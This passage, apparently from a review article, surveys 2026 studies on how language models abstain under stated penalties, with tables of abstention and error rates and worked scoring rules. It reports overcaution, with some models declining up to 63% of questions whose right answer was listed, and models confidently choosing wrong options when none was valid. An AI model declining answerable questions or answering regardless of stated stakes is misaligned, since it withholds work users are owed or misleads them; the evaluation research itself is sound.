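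Splitting the task into three requests helped. The model first answered, then stated its confidence, then decided whether to submit the answer. On GPQA at 1 to 8, this raised the six models' average score from −3.47 to −1.31 per question, still below the zero they would have scored by declining every question. The method slightly lowered scores at 4 to 1 and 8 to 1, where declining is always a mistake.

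*Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026) reports even less adjustment. As the stated penalty for a wrong answer rose from 0.1 to 100, neither the models' stated confidence nor their decisions to answer changed significantly. If a right answer earns one point and declining earns none, the confidence needed to justify answering rises from 9% to 99% over that range. Declining whenever stated confidence was below the threshold would still have avoided large losses.

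### When the wording matters more than the penalty

Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, tested the proposal from Kalai and colleagues on 12 versions of four small open models and found that the wording of the prompt strongly affected how often they abstained. Each prompt stated the threshold and the credit for abstaining. At a threshold of 75%, the models abstained on 20% of the questions on average. When Moon added the line "Reply with only your answer, or with 'I abstain'", they abstained on 91%.

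With that line in place, raising the threshold from 50% to 90% changed the abstention rate by less than one percentage point. Without it, the higher threshold lowered abstention by 5.5 points, although the rule calls for more abstention as the threshold rises. An experimenter who compared only a plain prompt with a prompt containing both the rule and the extra line might wrongly conclude that the stakes had made the models cautious. Ling and colleagues' results with "Unknown" are a reason for similar caution, since merely offering a way to decline can change how often models decline.

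Poor confidence estimates can't fully explain the failure. In another experiment, Moon told the models the probability that a candidate answer was right and asked whether to give it or abstain. The threshold still had almost no effect. Models in the box experiment did respond well to the stakes, perhaps because they were larger.

Experimenters who state a penalty can use Moon's design to check whether a model applies the rule consistently. They ask the same questions at several thresholds, changing only the numbers. A model that declines a question at 50% but answers it at 90% isn't applying the rule consistently. Some of the models Moon tested made this kind of reversal on up to 40% of the questions.

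The experimenter can also decide which answers count by collecting an answer and a confidence estimate for every question, then discarding answers below the threshold. Raising the threshold then never produces more answers, but the confidence estimates must be accurate. When Moon calibrated them on one set of trivia questions and used them on another, the method did worse at 75% than telling the model that it could reply "I abstain".

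### Removing the right option

A penalty test can also include questions on which every available answer is wrong. For *Penalty-Framed No-Valid-Option MCQA*, Kim and Jung (2026) took 1,118 mathematics problems with ten options each and removed the correct option from each problem. They told the models that a right answer would score 4 points, a wrong one −1 and a reply of "ABSTAIN" 0, and instructed them to abstain if no option was valid.

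A model might select a wrong option only because it never knew the answer. To allow for this, Kim and Jung also counted errors on just the problems that a model had solved in every run of the original test. Results for six of the nine models:

| Model | Accuracy on the original problems | Chose a wrong option after the deletion | The same, on problems it had reliably solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 98.3% | 11.6% | 10.2% |
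| GPT-5-mini | 97.5% | 14.4% | 12.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 96.7% | 20.7% | 19.4% |
| Gemini 3.0 Flash | 96.2% | 9.9% | 9.1% |
| Qwen3-8B | 91.4% | 11.0% | 8.6% |
| GPT-4.1-nano | 78.1% | 52.2% | 45.5% |

Qwen's low error rates are less impressive than they look, because they cover only the 77% of its replies that Kim and Jung could use.

The size of the penalty barely changed how often GPT-5-mini chose a wrong option on problems it had reliably solved. The rates were 13.1%, 12.8% and 13.2% at penalties of 0.5, 1 and 2. This is only weak evidence that models ignore stakes, because a model that has solved a problem should assign almost no probability to any remaining option being right, and so should abstain at all three penalties.

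Telling the models that every option might be wrong mattered much more. When the prompt stated the penalty but left this out, GPT-5-mini's error rate on these problems was 23.5%, and Gemini 3.0 Flash's was 31.2% instead of 9.1%. Some of those choices may have been reasonable. A model whose calculated answer isn't listed may have made an arithmetic error, and at 4 to 1 an option needs only a 20% chance of being right to be worth choosing.

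### Measuring both kinds of error

Deleting the right option shows whether a model abstains too little, but not whether it abstains too much. *Arctic Questions, Missing Answers* (Wilcox, Gao and colleagues, 2026) measured both errors with 194 questions based on findings from Arctic research. In one version, each question had the right answer, three wrong ones and "I abstain from answering". In the other, a fourth wrong answer replaced the right one. Eight models answered each version three times.

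| Model | Abstained with the right answer listed | Chose a wrong answer with the right one removed |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT 5.6 Terra | 0.0% | 98.5% |
| ChatGPT 5.6 Sol | 0.2% | 97.9% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 6.0% | 91.4% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 6.4% | 89.7% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 36.1% | 53.1% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 41.3% | 52.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 48.5% | 49.0% |
| ChatGPT Astra | 63.0% | 25.9% |

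The first column measures over-abstention and the second under-abstention. Models that did well on one did badly on the other, because most abstained about equally often in both versions. Removing the right answer raised abstention by only 5.05 percentage points on average. After correction for testing eight models, the increase was statistically significant for only two, Astra and Fable 5.1.

Much of this could be because the models hadn't learned the findings and so couldn't detect that the right answer was missing. Kim and Jung separately analysed the questions that each model could answer, but Wilcox and colleagues did not. Language models also wrote and checked Wilcox and colleagues' questions without expert review, so some of the answers marked right may be wrong.

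### The ratio is a choice of values

The Arctic results show how much the choice of penalty can matter. The published figures imply that, with the right answer listed, Sol got about 58% of the questions right and 42% wrong. Astra got about 34% right and only 3% wrong, and declined the rest. Their scores per 100 questions, with one point for each right answer, would be:

| Penalty for a wrong answer | ChatGPT 5.6 Sol | ChatGPT Astra |
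|---|---|---|
| 0 | 58 | 34 |
| 1 | 16 | 31 |
| 4 | −110 | 22 |

Astra moves ahead once the penalty for an error exceeds about 0.6 points. The right penalty depends on the harm that a wrong answer does and on what happens to a declined question, so no experiment can settle it. An error matters little in a brainstorming session but can be serious in a drug dose. A report can give scores at several penalties so that readers can use the one that fits their purpose. The Refusal Index can be calculated without choosing a penalty, but it doesn't show whether a model declines often enough for a particular use.

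The models in the Arctic test weren't told about these penalties and might have answered differently if they had been. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that tests without a stated rule are closer to ordinary use, because people rarely tell a chatbot how serious an error would be.

A score of zero for declining suits abstentions better than refusals, because a refusal from a provider's filter doesn't depend on the chance of being right or the penalty for being wrong.

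### Scoring numbers that can be nearly right

The threshold b/(a + b) applies when an answer is either right or wrong. Numerical predictions can be wrong by a little or a lot, so an experimenter who measures average error has to set a penalty for declining in the same units as the error. If that penalty is d, the model should answer when its expected error is less than d.

For the numerical question from the first section, suppose a model gives 14 an 80% chance and 9 a 20% chance. If the score is the absolute error, the best answer is 14, with an expected error of 0.2 × 5 = 1, so the model should decline only if the penalty for declining, d, is less than 1. With squared error, the best answer is the average, 13, and the expected error is 0.8 × 1² + 0.2 × 4² = 4. The choice of error measure therefore changes both the best answer and the threshold for declining. Because both kinds of error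 depend on the scale of the answer, the same d won't work for questions on very different scales, such as ages and populations, unless the experimenter rescales the errors first.

An alternative is to ask the model for a range and grade it with an interval score, where lower is better. For a 90% interval, the score is the interval's width plus 20 times the distance by which the true value falls outside it. The multiplier is 2/α, where α is the interval's allowed chance of a miss, here 0.10. If the true value is 14, an interval from 12 to 16 scores 4, and an interval from 10 to 13 scores 3 + 20 × 1 = 23.

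A model gets the best expected score by setting the ends of its range at the 5th and 95th percentiles of the values it considers likely. It can express doubt by widening the range instead of declining, though the rule penalizes the extra width. The overly narrow intervals that Epstein and colleagues found would often incur the larger penalty for missing the true value.

Some replies will still contain no range. The experimenter can score these as if they had given a default interval chosen before the test, such as the middle 90% of the outputs in the prompt's worked examples. Declining then receives a definite score, and a model can improve on that score only by giving a range more informative than the default.
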